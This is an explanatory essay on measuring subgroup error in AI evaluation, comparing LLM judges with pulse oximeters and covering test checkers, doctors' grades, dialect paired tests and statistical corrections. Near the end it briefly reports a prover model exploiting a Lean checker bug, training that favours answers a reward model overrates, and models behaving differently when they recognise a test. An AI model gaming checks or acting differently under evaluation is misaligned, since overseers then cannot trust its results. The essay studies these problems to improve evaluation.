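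Software tests are less thorough than other exact checkers because they cover only the behavior that somebody thought to test. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software and runs hidden tests on its fixes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared the results of those tests with the judgments of four people who maintain three of the projects. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had them review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who or what had written each one.

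The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR measured that inconsistency by having them review 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the test pass rate was still 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate.

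Like an oximeter that reads high, the tests gave false reassurance much more often than false alarms. Maintainers also reviewed fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found an acceptable fix for only one of those problems.

Whether a rejection counts as a test error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Some rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and those are test errors regardless. Others worked but were badly written, which counts as an error only if the evaluator wants to know whether a project could use them. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, so test scores could be more inflated for some developers' models than for others. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

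Maintainers' judgments are an imperfect reference too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 study of 659,501 proposed changes in which contributors' past dealings and social ties with a project raised their chance of acceptance more than including tests did. It also cites a 2026 study of 1,210 accepted bug fixes, which found that acceptance is a weak indicator of the code's later quality. METR's blind review deals with the influence of contributors' ties to a project, but not with the weak link between acceptance and later quality.

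Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged. They didn't review the other 445 this way, so the audit could have missed broken tasks, much as hospitals missed falsely normal readings that they hadn't checked.

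Despite these faults, an exact checker makes subgroup error easier to find. It can check every answer at almost no cost, and a researcher can then sort the results by language, topic or model. The researcher still has to make sure the checker tests the right thing for every group.

### Doctors' grades and later events

There is no exact way to check medical answers, so evaluators ask doctors. HealthBench, a test published by OpenAI, includes 60,896 judgments by doctors on whether an answer met a particular criterion. Doctors' judgments are the closest equivalent to a blood gas test, because they are trusted but too expensive to collect every time.

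*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used such labels to validate an AI judge that graded different material. The judge, GPT-4.1, graded 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results, using 41,180 criteria. The researchers tested it on 3,000 cases that doctors had graded for HealthBench. It scored 0.707 on macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which is almost the same as the 0.709 in HealthBench's original paper.

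That check is useful, but it used answers from other systems, not Google's summaries. It also covered only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, whereas 85% of the criteria in the study were each written for a single conversation. The check could therefore miss an error specific to Google's summaries or to the single-conversation criteria, much as an oximeter's results in healthy volunteers may not hold for hospital patients.

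Evaluators can eventually check a forecast against what happened. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935).

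An event is a better reference than an opinion because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the forecast sounded. If an LLM judge prefers forecasts written in polished English, developers can use the outcomes to check whether those forecasts were better. But the outcomes may not be known for months, and a developer may have replaced the judge by then. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability was right, since an event with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten.

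The shortage of outcomes is worse within subgroups. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored AI forecasters on 297 questions, but the professionals answered only 99 of them. The AI team did worse than the professionals on 63 yes-or-no questions and nine multiple-choice questions, and better on 21 numerical ones. Metaculus advises readers not to give these differences much credence. Subgroup error can be defined and measured once outcomes are known, but it takes a long time to find.

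### Disputed references and missing ones

People can agree about every fact in a case and still disagree about whether a joke is offensive or an answer is helpful. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, explain how this differs from the oximeter problem. They say that labels are biased when the chance that a label matches the thing of interest differs between groups:

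P(Y* = Ỹ | group A) ≠ P(Y* = Ỹ | everyone else)

Ỹ is the recorded label, and Y* is what the evaluator wants to know. For an oximeter, Ỹ is SpO2 and Y* is SaO2. Li and colleagues give the oximeter as an example where everybody agrees on Y* but the measurement is less accurate for some people. They point out that nobody can detect such bias from data alone, because someone has to choose Y* first.

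Suppose ten people rate a post written in African American English. The three who speak the dialect find it harmless, and the other seven find it offensive. An LLM judge that flags the post is right according to the majority but wrong according to the dialect's speakers. Ratings from a thousand more people wouldn't settle which group's view should count. Subgroup error is undefined until the evaluator decides, and that decision could determine whether the judge looks fair or biased.

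In the last kind of case, evaluators can't reliably tell good work from bad. The Navier–Stokes effort shows that such cases are close. An exact checker could verify the final proof, but the agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) on the way to it. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 700 years to read them all. Evaluators must therefore rely on samples or automated monitors to judge whether the agents reasoned soundly or behaved safely along the way. Even in a sample, an expert may be unable to tell whether an unproved idea is promising or mistaken.

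Such a question may well have a right answer. If a monitor misses more errors in one kind of research than in another, that subgroup error is real, but nobody can measure it until someone finds a way to check the research.

### What evaluators can do that clinicians can't

If no one draws blood when an oximeter reads 94%, the patient's true SaO2 at that moment can't be measured later. AI outputs can be stored and reviewed later. METR took its AI-written fixes from earlier test runs that the research group Epoch AI had stored, and had maintainers review them. A researcher who suspects a new kind of error can therefore go back to old answers and have people label them.

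An AI evaluation can be rechecked later only if somebody kept the right records. In one experiment, Yang, Hou and Yang had pairs of LLM judges debate before reaching a verdict. If the software couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. It didn't save the judges' full responses or log these failures, so nobody can tell how many verdicts came from this rule. Developers may also have to delete users' conversations, the texts that best represent ordinary use, for privacy reasons.

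Evaluators can also check a random sample of cases. In a hospital, this would mean putting a needle into the arteries of patients who have no medical need for it. Reading a random sample of answers takes time and money but normally harms no one, though violent or abusive text can distress readers. Random sampling avoids selective verification, and evaluators can take extra cases from a small group when they need a more precise estimate. If they use these methods, they can find subgroup error much more easily.

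### What a rewritten answer proves

The most distinctive advantage of AI evaluation is that a researcher can change one feature of an answer and have the judge score it again. Researchers can't change a patient's skin color this way, and the nearest equivalent in oximetry was the study of pigs with patches of dark and light skin. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) built 17,479 sets of matched texts from real tweets in African American English, and each set includes a standard English version.

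A paired test can reveal errors without human grades. If two texts mean the same thing, a model that classifies sentiment as positive, negative or neutral should give both the same label. When the labels differ, at least one is wrong. The labels differed for 15 to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model. If every pair had matched in meaning, each model would have mislabeled at least half that share of the texts, or about 8 to 27%.

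The comparison also rules out some explanations that are hard to exclude in hospital studies. Each text serves as its own control, so differences in subject or difficulty between groups can't produce the gap. If a researcher randomly changed only the dialect, a consistent change in score would be good evidence that the dialect caused it.

But a rewrite can change more than the dialect. Gemini 3 Flash translated the tweets into standard English and then back. The researchers repeated the comparison using only tweets whose back-translation received the same label from the model as the original and sounded natural to native speakers. For one model, Gemma 3, the share of pairs with matching labels rose only from 84.9% to 86.6%, so unstable translations probably don't explain most of its mismatches. Three native speakers also reviewed 2,000 examples, and all three agreed on whether the meaning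 had survived in 91.3% of them.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used a second model to check whether matched texts had the same meaning. The model turned each text into a list of numbers, and the paper measured how closely the lists agreed, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Rule-based rewrites scored above 0.98 and human rewrites of tweets scored 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. These scores suggest that the rewrites made no large changes in meaning, but they are themselves a proxy for meaning. Texts with a few letters scrambled scored 0.956, higher than the human rewrites, so the score partly measures how much the spelling and wording changed.

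*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier work showing that artificial dialect understates the effect of real dialect. Software can drop an "is" or change a spelling, but people who speak a dialect may also choose different topics, examples and ways of making a point. A paired test holds those differences fixed, so it can't measure how much they affect a judge in ordinary use.

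The result also depends on what the researcher changes. Yang found that reward models scored isolated words exclusive to African American English higher than words exclusive to standard English. When the models scored full passages of reasoning, some penalised the dialect, and the penalty varied with the model and the task. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different ways of signalling a person's identity led to different findings about bias. A judge that passes one paired test may therefore fail another for the same group.

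The layout of the test also affects how much bias it finds. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), language models rated how sophisticated tweets seemed. They gave the lowest rating to tweets in African American English 2,576 more times than to tweets in standard English when shown one tweet at a time, and 4,211 more times when shown the two together. A side-by-side test is more likely to expose a bias, but it may overstate the harm if the judge normally rates one answer at a time.

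A paired test can't find an error that is the same in both versions. If a judge approves a dangerous dose in standard English and again in dialect, its verdicts match but are both wrong. The test is strongest when the original answer has a known label, because the evaluator can then tell which version the judge got wrong when its verdicts differ. Without a known label, the test still makes differences between groups easier to find, but the overall error rate remains unknown.

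### Human labels disagree, and may share the proxy's bias

A co-oximeter measures blood outside the body, so the patient's skin can't affect it. This independence allowed blood tests to expose the oximeter's error. Human labels are less precise than a co-oximeter, and often less independent of the proxy.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the graded cases, most of which had two graders. If every disagreement came from independent mistakes, each doctor would be wrong about 13% of the time. Some of the disagreements are surely reasonable differences of opinion, so the 13% figure is only a rough guide.

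Even a lower rate of labeling error can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 answers, 100 of them bad. A judge passes every good answer but misses 10% of the bad ones in Group A and 30% in Group B. Human labels are wrong at random for 5% of all answers, so they mark 140 answers as bad in each group. Of these, 45 are good answers that the judge correctly passed, but they count as misses. The judge's apparent miss rates are therefore 39% and 53%, which makes Group B's rate look about a third higher than Group A's when it is actually three times as high.

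The harm comes mainly from mislabeling good answers as bad, because there are nine times as many good answers as bad ones. Random labeling mistakes therefore make subgroup error harder to find, especially when bad answers are rare. Having several people label each answer would help, as long as they don't all make the same mistake.

Removing unusually strict or lenient doctors would do little to reduce disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of seven outlying doctors reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguity in a question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Writing clearer test questions would therefore give evaluators a somewhat better reference, although missing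 context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Disagreement among human graders also makes it hard to measure how good an AI judge is. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of medical language models, the judge Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against doctors' grades, while doctors scored 0.672 against one another. These scores support using the judge in place of one more doctor, but they don't show that it is right where the doctors are wrong, or that it does equally well for every group of patients.

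Shared bias is worse than random disagreement because more labels can't average it away. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,471 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as offensive or harmless. They built a deliberately bad set of labels by using the label for each tweet from the worker whose accuracy differed most between tweets in African American English and other tweets. They trained a classifier on these labels and tested it in two ways.

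As the classifier received more training data, its accuracy gap between dialects shrank toward zero when measured against the biased labels but grew when measured against better ones. Under the biased labels, the classifier also appeared to work better on African American English when it actually worked worse, so a developer using those labels would have tried to help the wrong group.

This was a worst case, and the better labels were majority votes of crowd workers. Still, the case shows why high agreement between a judge and its human raters can be misleading. If both wrongly flag the same 20 harmless posts, the judge appears to make no errors. A better judge that passed all 20 would seem to have missed 20 offensive posts. Shared bias can hide subgroup error or reverse its apparent direction.

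### Subgroups that nobody has named

Hospitals often failed to record skin color, but researchers knew that it might matter. An AI judge may do badly on answers that nobody has thought of as a group, such as answers to questions that mix two medical problems or come from people who understate their symptoms.

The HealthBench grades suggest that the available labels may help little. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for features that could predict where doctors would disagree. They found no significant difference between any two of the 26 medical specialties they compared. A model that used features such as the length and wording of the text scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and models that used the text's meaning scored slightly below 0.5. HealthBench's own labels for theme and type of criterion explained almost none of the case-by-case variation in grades.

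Disagreement between doctors is different from error by a judge, and some of it is chance, since most cases have only two grades. But if a judge's errors are scattered in a similar way, sorting them by the obvious categories would reveal nothing. Errors are harder to find when the affected subgroups have no name than they were in oximetry, where physics gave researchers a reason to suspect melanin.

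Stored text partly makes up for this. If someone later suspects that a judge makes errors when users understate their symptoms, they can search old conversations for such cases and label them. They can't do this for features that the text doesn't reveal. A user's age or disability, for example, may affect what they need from an answer without appearing in their question.

### Judges change, and systems learn to satisfy them

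A hospital may keep the same oximeters for years, whereas a developer can replace an LLM judge quickly. A newer judge is not necessarily better for a particular task, however. Yang, Hou and Yang compared successive judges on the same answers and found no reliable change in accuracy in any of nine comparisons between consecutive MiniMax releases. No judge was the best on all four datasets.

An upgrade can also raise a judge's average accuracy while lowering it for a small group. If a new judge is two points more accurate on 90% of answers and ten points less accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy rises by 0.8 points. A subgroup check on the old version would not detect this change. *MeditronFO* avoids one part of the problem by comparing models only under the same judge. Changing judges makes subgroup error harder to track, but evaluators can run each new version on stored answers that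 people have labelled.

A deeper difference is that training favors answers the reward model scores too highly, whereas a patient's oxygen level doesn't shift toward whatever produces a better reading. A manufacturer might still tune an oximeter to pass an approval test.

A simple model shows how this can create a gap between groups. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error:

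score = quality + error

Both parts follow bell curves, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero in both groups, but its standard deviation is 0.5 in Group A and 1 in Group B. A developer generates 16 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the proxy overrates the chosen answer by

1.77 × SD_error² / √(SD_quality² + SD_error²)

where 1.77 is how far the highest of 16 values from a standard bell curve lies above the mean, on average. The result is 0.4 in Group A and 1.25 in Group B. Before selection, the proxy had no average bias in either group. Afterwards it overrates both, and Group B three times as much. The answers in both groups do improve, but Group B's improve less, even though their scores rise more.

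Training involves many rounds of adjustment instead of one choice among 16 answers, so the real effect could be larger or smaller. The example still explains why a good result on ordinary answers, collected before training, may not hold for the answers a trained system learns to write. The error can be easier to find with new labels collected after training than with the old ones, because it has grown by then.

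Even exact checkers can have loopholes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let an incomplete proof appear to succeed. The bug affected at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. The researchers argue that models trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs can't show that training caused the behavior, but they show that a checker can err in the developer's favor. Some models may also recognize when they are being tested and behave differently, in which case even accurate labels would describe only their behavior during tests.

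The table compares the blood gas with the five kinds of reference in AI evaluation.

| Reference | Main obstacle to checking | Effect on subgroup error |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial blood gas | Painful, so rare and selective | Measurable with enough pairs and a record of skin color |
| Exact checker (proofs, software tests) | Covers only what somebody specified | Easiest to find |
| Expert labels (medical answers) | Expensive, and experts disagree | Measurable, but disagreement and shared bias can hide it |
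| Later outcomes (forecasts) | Delay, and few events per group | Measurable, but slow to find |
| Disputed judgment (offensiveness, helpfulness) | No agreement on whose view counts | Undefined until someone chooses a standard |
| No trusted reference (work that evaluators can't judge) | Nobody can reliably tell good work from bad | May exist, but nobody can measure it yet |

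## How to find and correct subgroup error with few trusted labels

An evaluator can have people label a random sample of outputs, estimate from those labels how often an LLM judge errs, and use that estimate to correct the judge's results. But if the judge errs more often in a small group, correcting with its average error rates fixes the overall figure and can make the group's figure less accurate. To avoid this, the evaluator needs trusted labels from the group itself, usually more of them than a random sample provides.

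### Correcting a judge's count

Suppose a judge flags outputs that it considers unsafe. Some flags are correct and some are false alarms, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* applies it to LLM judges. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 13.5% of outputs, the true rate is 0.085 / 0.85, or 10%.

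Even a low false-positive rate makes the raw figure too high, because safe outputs greatly outnumber unsafe ones, and the problem gets worse as unsafe outputs become rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% reports about 0.19%, nearly double. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

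The formula works only under the conditions set out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 1, meaning the judge flags a larger share of unsafe outputs than of safe ones. If they add up to exactly 1, the flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is only slightly above 1, a small error in any input causes a large error in the result.

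The judge must also have the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled outputs as on the outputs under evaluation. The share of unsafe outputs does not need to match, so an evaluator can reuse labels from an earlier batch that had more unsafe outputs. But the condition fails if the judge does worse on, say, long answers or one dialect, and the two sets contain different proportions of them.

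An evaluator who chooses which outputs to label by the judge's verdict, or because they look difficult, will also get distorted error rates unless they weight the results. Selective blood tests cause the same problem. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) checked the same automatic scorer on a set of mostly difficult responses and on a balanced set. For one type of prompt, 63% of the scorer's flags were correct in the difficult set and 97% in the balanced one.

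Human labels reveal the judge's error rates only approximately, so the corrected figure needs a margin of error. Lee and colleagues give this variance:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m_safe + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m_unsafe] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

F is the flagged rate among n outputs, T is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. m_safe and m_unsafe are the numbers of outputs labelled safe and unsafe. The 95% interval is T plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of the variance, with small adjustments when labels are few. Judge verdicts are inexpensive, so n can be large enough to make the first term of the variance nearly zero, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

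Lee and colleagues tested the interval in a simulation with 200 labels and a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. The interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whereas an interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the corrected intervals contained each model's true win rate at least 95% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

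### One correction applied to two groups

In an invented example, a judge misses a larger share of unsafe outputs in Group B than in Group A. Group A supplies 90% of the outputs and Group B 10%. In both groups, 10% of outputs are unsafe and the judge's specificity is 95%. Its sensitivity is 90% in Group A and 60% in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Flagged by the judge | 13.5% | 10.5% |
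| Corrected with the judge's average error rates | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Group B looks safer because the judge misses more of its unsafe outputs. Across both groups, the judge flags 13.2% of outputs and its sensitivity averages 87%, so the pooled correction gives 0.082 / 0.82, or 10%. An evaluator who checks only this pooled rate would conclude the correction had worked.

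But applying the same average error rates to Group B lowers its figure from 10.5% to 6.7%, further from the true rate of 10%. The uncorrected figure was close only because the judge's 45 false alarms per 1,000 outputs roughly cancelled its 40 misses. The pooled correction removes about the right number of false alarms but adds back too few misses. It also widens the false gap between the groups from 3.0 to 3.7 points.

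Crayton gives a formula for the false part of any such gap. A group's rate is off by

false-positive rate × (1 − true rate) − false-negative rate × true rate

and the measured gap is off by the difference between the two groups' values. In the example these are +3.5 points in Group A and +0.5 in Group B, which accounts for the whole 3-point gap. The formula also shows that a judge with identical error rates in both groups can still distort the comparison if one group has more unsafe outputs.

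Crayton applied the formula to a test in which six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists. The "groups" were different prompts, such as one asking the model to reconsider its answer and one insisting that the film was real. In a balanced check of 288 responses, the scorer had a pooled F1 of 0.916, which most researchers would accept. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another, but each prompt had only 48 responses, so chance could explain differences of that size (p = 0.11).

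A larger check of 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. The scorer measured a 9.3-point rise in the rate of unsupported claims when the follow-up expressed confidence in the model's knowledge instead of being neutral. The rise was only 2.3 points under the reference labels, indistinguishable from zero. Those labels came from another language model, so the study shows that two automatic graders can disagree about an effect, but not that the reference was right.

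### How many labels the small group needs

Lee and colleagues suggest, as future work, estimating error rates for each kind of response, correcting each kind separately and then combining the results. This gives the right answer for the two groups above, but it is hard to get enough unsafe outputs from Group B to estimate the judge's sensitivity there.

A random sample of 500 outputs would contain about 50 from Group B, of which about five would be unsafe. The judge would typically catch three of the five. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 15% to 95%, which includes Group A's 90%. The gap in sensitivity between the groups would be statistically significant only about one time in three.

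Estimating Group B's sensitivity to within 10 points takes about 92 unsafe outputs:

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92

Since 10% of Group B's outputs are unsafe, the evaluator would need about 920 labels from Group B. If the evaluator sampled from all outputs at random, they would need 9,200 labels, because nine out of ten would go to Group A. Showing only that a gap exists takes fewer labels. About 32 unsafe outputs from each group, or 320 labels per group, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 60%.

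In Crayton's study, having too few labels made a correction too imprecise to use. The scorer measured an 11.3-point difference between two prompts, while the reference labels gave 7.0 points. Correcting each prompt separately, with error rates from 48 responses per prompt, moved the difference in the right direction, to 3.2 points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates would take about 292 labelled negatives (responses with no unsupported claim) per prompt.

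### Sampling by group

The obvious remedy is to set a quota of human labels for each group. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes the standard method. The evaluator draws a random sample within each group, averages its human labels, and weights each average by the group's share of all outputs.

With 250 labels from each group instead of 500 drawn at random, the evaluator would have about 25 unsafe outputs from Group B instead of five, and would detect the sensitivity gap more often than not. The overall estimate would be less precise, because Group A supplies most of the outputs but would get only half the labels. If the evaluator relied on human labels alone, the margin of error on the overall unsafe rate would grow from about 2.6 to 3.4 points. That loss of precision seems acceptable unless people will use only the overall rate.

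*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* finds that sampling by group saves the most labels when, among other conditions, the judge predicts human ratings well in some groups and poorly in others. An evaluator who suspects subgroup error therefore has good reason to sample this way. The best quotas depend on differences between groups that can only be measured with labels, but a small pilot sample can help set the quotas.

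Quotas don't help much if unsafe outputs are very rare in every group. If only one output in 1,000 is unsafe, finding 92 takes about 92,000 random labels from the group. Pinterest eases this problem by using a separate risk score to give riskier content a higher chance of being sampled. The estimate then weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance, as in the correction for selective blood tests. Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, this raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times.

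Risk scores can also be used too aggressively. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, multiplying each item's weight by its risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights. A similar problem would arise if the score were low for the same unsafe Group B outputs that the judge misses. The weighted estimate would be right on average, but it would depend on the few missed outputs that happened to be sampled.

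Pinterest also uses a single daily sample to compare countries, types of page and other segments. This is efficient, but an LLM supplies most of the labels. If the LLM misses more violations in one language, the comparison between countries is biased in the same way as the raw comparison of Groups A and B. More LLM labels would reduce the random error but not this bias, so the human check has to be large enough in each language to measure it.

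Groups shrink further when researchers combine attributes, such as dialect and age. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) analyses such groups with a single regression instead of estimating each one separately, and reports reliable results for groups with fewer than 25 observations. The approach works best when groups that share attributes also have similar errors. If the judge has a problem specific to one combination, the regression could hide it by pulling that group's estimate toward those of similar groups.

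### Combining judge verdicts with human labels

An evaluator who has 920 human labels from Group B could ignore the judge and count how many of the labeled outputs are unsafe, which gives a margin of error of 1.9 points. The correction formula uses the same labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and its margin is 3.0 points, so using the judge in Group B makes the estimate less precise. In Group A, where the judge is more accurate, the formula has the smaller margin.

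Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the corrected result to beat human labels alone, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Their formula implies that if 10% of outputs are unsafe, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 93% on both for the correction to be worthwhile.

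Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, usually makes better use of the labels. It adds a human correction to the judge's average:

estimate = average judge verdict on all outputs + average of (human label − judge verdict) on labelled outputs

An unsafe label or verdict counts as 1 and a safe one as 0, and the difference is the label minus the verdict. In 1,000 outputs from Group B, the judge misses 40 unsafe ones and raises 45 false alarms, so the average difference is −0.5 points. Adding this to the judge's unsafe rate of 10.5% gives an estimate of 10%. In Group A, the judge's rate is 13.5% and the average difference is −3.5 points, which also gives 10%. The evaluator has to calculate the difference within each group, because applying the pooled difference of −3.2 points to Group B would give 7.3%.

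*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts receive. The table shows each method's margin of error in the invented example, with 920 random labels from each group and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points |
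| Correction formula | ±1.7 points | ±3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.5 points | ±1.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.3 points | ±1.6 points |

In Group B, prediction-powered inference hardly improves on using human labels alone, and PPI++ does so only modestly. A judge saves the most human labeling in the groups it grades well, so Group B needs more human labels than Group A for the same precision.

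The savings can still be worthwhile when labels are very scarce. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) combined 30 human labels with judgments from Claude 3 Sonnet to measure the quality of search results. The standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels alone would give. In a working system, 100 human labels were enough to identify the best of three versions, and a test on customers confirmed the ranking.

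The main weakness of prediction-powered inference is that it needs labelled outputs that represent the outputs under evaluation. Suppose that half of the labelled outputs from Group B are unsafe because the evaluator reused a set built for studying failures. The average human-minus-judge difference is then +17.5 points, so the method estimates that 28% of Group B's outputs are unsafe. The correction formula would still give 10% if the judge's error rates were the same in both sets. The formula is therefore safer for old or deliberately unbalanced labels. Prediction-powered inference is usually better for a fresh random sample.

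Most versions also assume that the evaluator fixed the sampling plan in advance. An evaluator who adds labels from Group B whenever the results look suspicious needs one of the newer methods that allow for this.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

With only a handful of labels, an estimate of the judge's sensitivity can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which comes from the human labels and narrows as labels accumulate. Subject to that limit, the method finds the unsafe rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that together best explain the human labels and judge verdicts.

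The researchers tested the method on toxic comments and potentially unsafe chatbot answers. Its mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, including PPI++. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and treated each group separately had up to about 30% less error than the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when the fewest labels were available.

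Those improvements came from groups based on the judge's confidence, so they don't show how well the method works for dialects or languages. A judge can be equally confident about outputs in Groups A and B while making more mistakes in B, and sorting outputs by confidence would not separate the two groups.

If the range excludes the judge's true error rates, the estimate stays biased however many outputs the judge grades. A range based on all labels would centre on a sensitivity near 87%, and could exclude Group B's 60% and pull its estimate toward the false 6.7%. A range based only on Group B's five unsafe outputs, three of them caught, would run from about 36 to 78%, which includes the true sensitivity but restricts the estimate very little. Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, a wrong false-positive rate distorts the estimate more than a wrong sensitivity does. The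 false-positive rate is easier to measure, though, because safe outputs are plentiful.

### Recalibrating the judge for many groups at once

The methods so far correct a group's total and leave individual verdicts unchanged. Multicalibration adjusts the judge's confidence in each verdict. Among all cases where the judge gives 70% confidence that people will prefer the first answer, people should prefer it about 70% of the time. A multicalibrated judge approximately meets this standard within each of many groups, including overlapping ones.

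*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tests a method for this on five sets of paired answers with human preferences. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, and a second program learns from the human labels where the judge's confidence tends to be wrong. Nobody has to specify the groups in advance, as long as the pattern of errors shows up in those numbers.

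The researchers measured errors linked to the order of the answers, their length, and whether a model from the judge's own family had written them. The median reduction in calibration error was about 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The adjustment also made the judge's choices match human preferences more often, by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

When the program was also given group information, in this case which answer was longer, the remaining length-related error fell by an average of 32%. This is a good reason to record language, dialect or topic when the information is available, just as hospitals needed a record of skin color.

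But multicalibration still needs labels from the groups it is meant to protect. Order-related error fell to 2.8% on the largest dataset, which had about 74,000 pairs, but was still 13.4% on the smallest, which had 709. According to the paper, the method's guarantees weaken for rare groups and may not cover groups missing from the labelled data. The experiments also didn't test dialects or groups of people, so the results are promising but indirect evidence about subgroup error in general.

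Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that the judge will catch unsafe outputs. In the invented example, 1.2% of the outputs that the judge passes in Group A are unsafe, and 4.5% in Group B. A multicalibrated judge would assign those probabilities to the outputs it passes, and its average probability in each group would correctly be 10%. But both probabilities are far below 50%, so a judge that flags only outputs more likely to be unsafe than safe would still miss 40% of the unsafe outputs in Group B. To catch them, it would need information that separates unsafe outputs from safe ones.

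### Why a fixed offset does not repair an oximeter

Oximeters have the same limitation. If they read about one point higher in Black patients, hospitals could in theory subtract a point from those patients' readings. Patwari, Huang and Bonetta-Misteli (2022) tested this correction in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction*, using 218,000 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements from American intensive care units.

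The average error was 2.60 points in Black patients and 1.58 in White patients. Subtracting the difference from Black patients' readings would equalize the averages, but it would not narrow the spread of errors, which was also wider in Black patients. Oximeters were off by more than 10 points in 8.1% of pairs from Black patients and 4.9% of pairs from White patients.

Patwari and colleagues then measured how well a single reading detects an SaO2 below 88%. Subtracting two points from a patient's readings has the same effect as raising the alarm threshold by two points, so they compared different thresholds.

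| Patients and alarm line | Low oxygen detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| White patients, below 88.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Black patients, below 88.5% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Black patients, below 90.5% | 29.4% | 4.0% |

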